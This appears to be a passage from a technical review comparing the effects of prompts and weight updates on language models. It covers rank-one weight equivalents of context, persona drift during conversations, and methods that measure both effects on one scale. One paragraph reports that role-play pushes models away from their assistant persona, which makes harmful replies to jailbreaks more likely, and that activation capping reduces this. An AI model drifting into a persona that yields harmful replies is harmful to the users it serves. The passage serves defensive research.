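For a single layer, one can translate the effect of a prompt into a weight change exactly. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and passes a vector to a small network, which begins by multiplying that vector by a weight matrix W. Call the vector a when the model reads a token without some piece of context, and a′ when it reads the same token with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the context and changing W by

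ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

gives the same output. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖². Adding this to Wa gives Wa′, which is what the network received with the context in place. ΔW has rank 1. Of all the matrices that one could add to W to turn the result for a into Wa′, it has the smallest Frobenius norm.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 0.5). Then a′ − a is (0, 0.5), and ΔW has 0.5 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. The norm of ΔW is 0.5. The changed matrix, W + ΔW, maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), as required.

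An ordinary update applies a single Δθ to every input, but ΔW is different for every token, so this 0.5 is not comparable to the distance between two versions of a model. Suppose the same context changes another token's vector from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The first ΔW has no effect on (0, 1), so this token needs its own, with 0.5 in the upper right corner. The sum of the two matrices gives the right result for both tokens. But if the context leaves a third token's vector at (1, 1), the summed matrix wrongly changes it to (1.5, 1.5).

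The norm of ΔW is ‖W(a′ − a)‖/‖a‖, so it also depends on the length of a. If a were (2, 0) and a′ were (2, 0.5), the context would add the same amount but the norm would be 0.25. In effect, the norm measures the change in activations relative to their size. Computing it requires running the model on the text in question, so it lacks the main practical advantage of weight distance.

Dherin and colleagues extend the formula to whole transformers, where each block also needs a change to a bias vector. In a 10-layer model trained on linear regression, the outputs with context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a version for a more general block, again with a rank-one change, but leaves models trained on language for later work.

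A fixed weight change can sometimes approximate the effect of a context. In a one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single matrix to the separate weight changes for up to 100 queries. As they added queries, the model's predictions for new queries with this matrix came closer to its predictions with the context. They note that, in general, no single update can reproduce the effect of a context exactly.

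### Persona drift within a conversation

A model's persona can drift during a conversation as well as through fine-tuning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded its activations. They defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average activation across the roles.

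Other models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position on the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from that position in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, with each of three simulated users.

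The drift depended mostly on the latest message. A regression on the content of that message predicted the next reply's position on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models in their usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands for self-reflection moved them away from it.

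Lu and colleagues also began 2,750 short conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with harmful requests. The farther the first reply lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Preventing activations from falling below a set point on the axis, which doesn't change the weights, cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores.

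In those conversations the user's messages changed from turn to turn, so it is hard to separate the effect of the history from that of the latest message. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", at 12 points in a real coding session of 1,242 user turns. At each point they questioned a copy of the session and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner.

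A model would typically say it had no preferences after the filler, but after the real session it might choose Python and explain why. In 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 lower after the session than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later extension, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects caused similar shifts, so the drift did not require the history of one particular project. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as coding tools do when they run out of space, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average.

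The size of the effect depends heavily on which model is the judge. In the larger set, the average gap was 0.165 on the main judge's scores but below zero on those of some of the other four judges. On all five judges' scores, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The 23-model comparison is also weakened because most of those models were continuing a session that a Claude model had written, and may have partly copied its manner.

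Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that paired models moved towards each other's usual style in 20-turn debates. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Drift within a conversation is usually easy to undo. Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder and a short example, about 78 tokens in all, and nearly every model returned to its usual manner. A persona shift from fine-tuning, by contrast, is present at the start of every new conversation.

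### Prompts and weights on one scale

These studies use CKA, positions on an axis and judges' scores, none of which converts into the KL or total variation that researchers report for weight updates. A direct comparison has to measure prompt changes and weight changes in the same way.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) comes close to comparing prompt changes with weight changes. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt. They scored each model by a KL divergence, which is lower when the model's output matches the requested distribution better. They tested each original model and two fine-tuned variants of it on four versions of the prompt, one of which gave the distribution's parameters in JSON.

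Fine-tuning had a larger effect than rewording the prompt. In all 12 models, both fine-tuned variants scored better with their worst wording than the original model did with its best. For four of the larger models, the fine-tuned scores varied by at most 0.06 across wordings. One variant of Qwen3-1.7B was more sensitive to wording. Its divergence was 1.10 with the JSON wording and 0.53 to 0.73 with the others.

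The result is unsurprising, because the training targeted the skill that the score measures. An update's side effects on other tasks could easily be smaller than the effect of rewording the prompt. The score measures distance from a target, so two models can get the same score while giving quite different outputs.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of the prompt and the weights within a single answer. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The method runs a fine-tuned model with the stored results of its original version, or the reverse. It then uses KL divergence to place the output on a scale from 0 (identical to the original model) to 1 (identical to the fine-tuned one). If a fine-tuned model with the original's stored results scored near 0, most of the change in its behaviour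 would come from how it reads the prompt. The scale is harder to interpret when the mixture behaves like neither model.

On ordinary tasks, a team could compare the effect of a weight update with the effect of rewording the prompt. It could run the model from before and after the update on two wordings of each question, then measure how much the probability of answer A changes with the update and how much it changes with the wording.

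| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New model | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The update causes a total variation of 0.15 with the first wording and 0.08 with the second, while rewording causes 0.10 in the old model and 0.13 in the new one. The update makes A less likely with the first wording and more likely with the second, so the probability of A falls by only 3.5 percentage points on average. A team that tested only the first wording would have reported a fall of 15 points.
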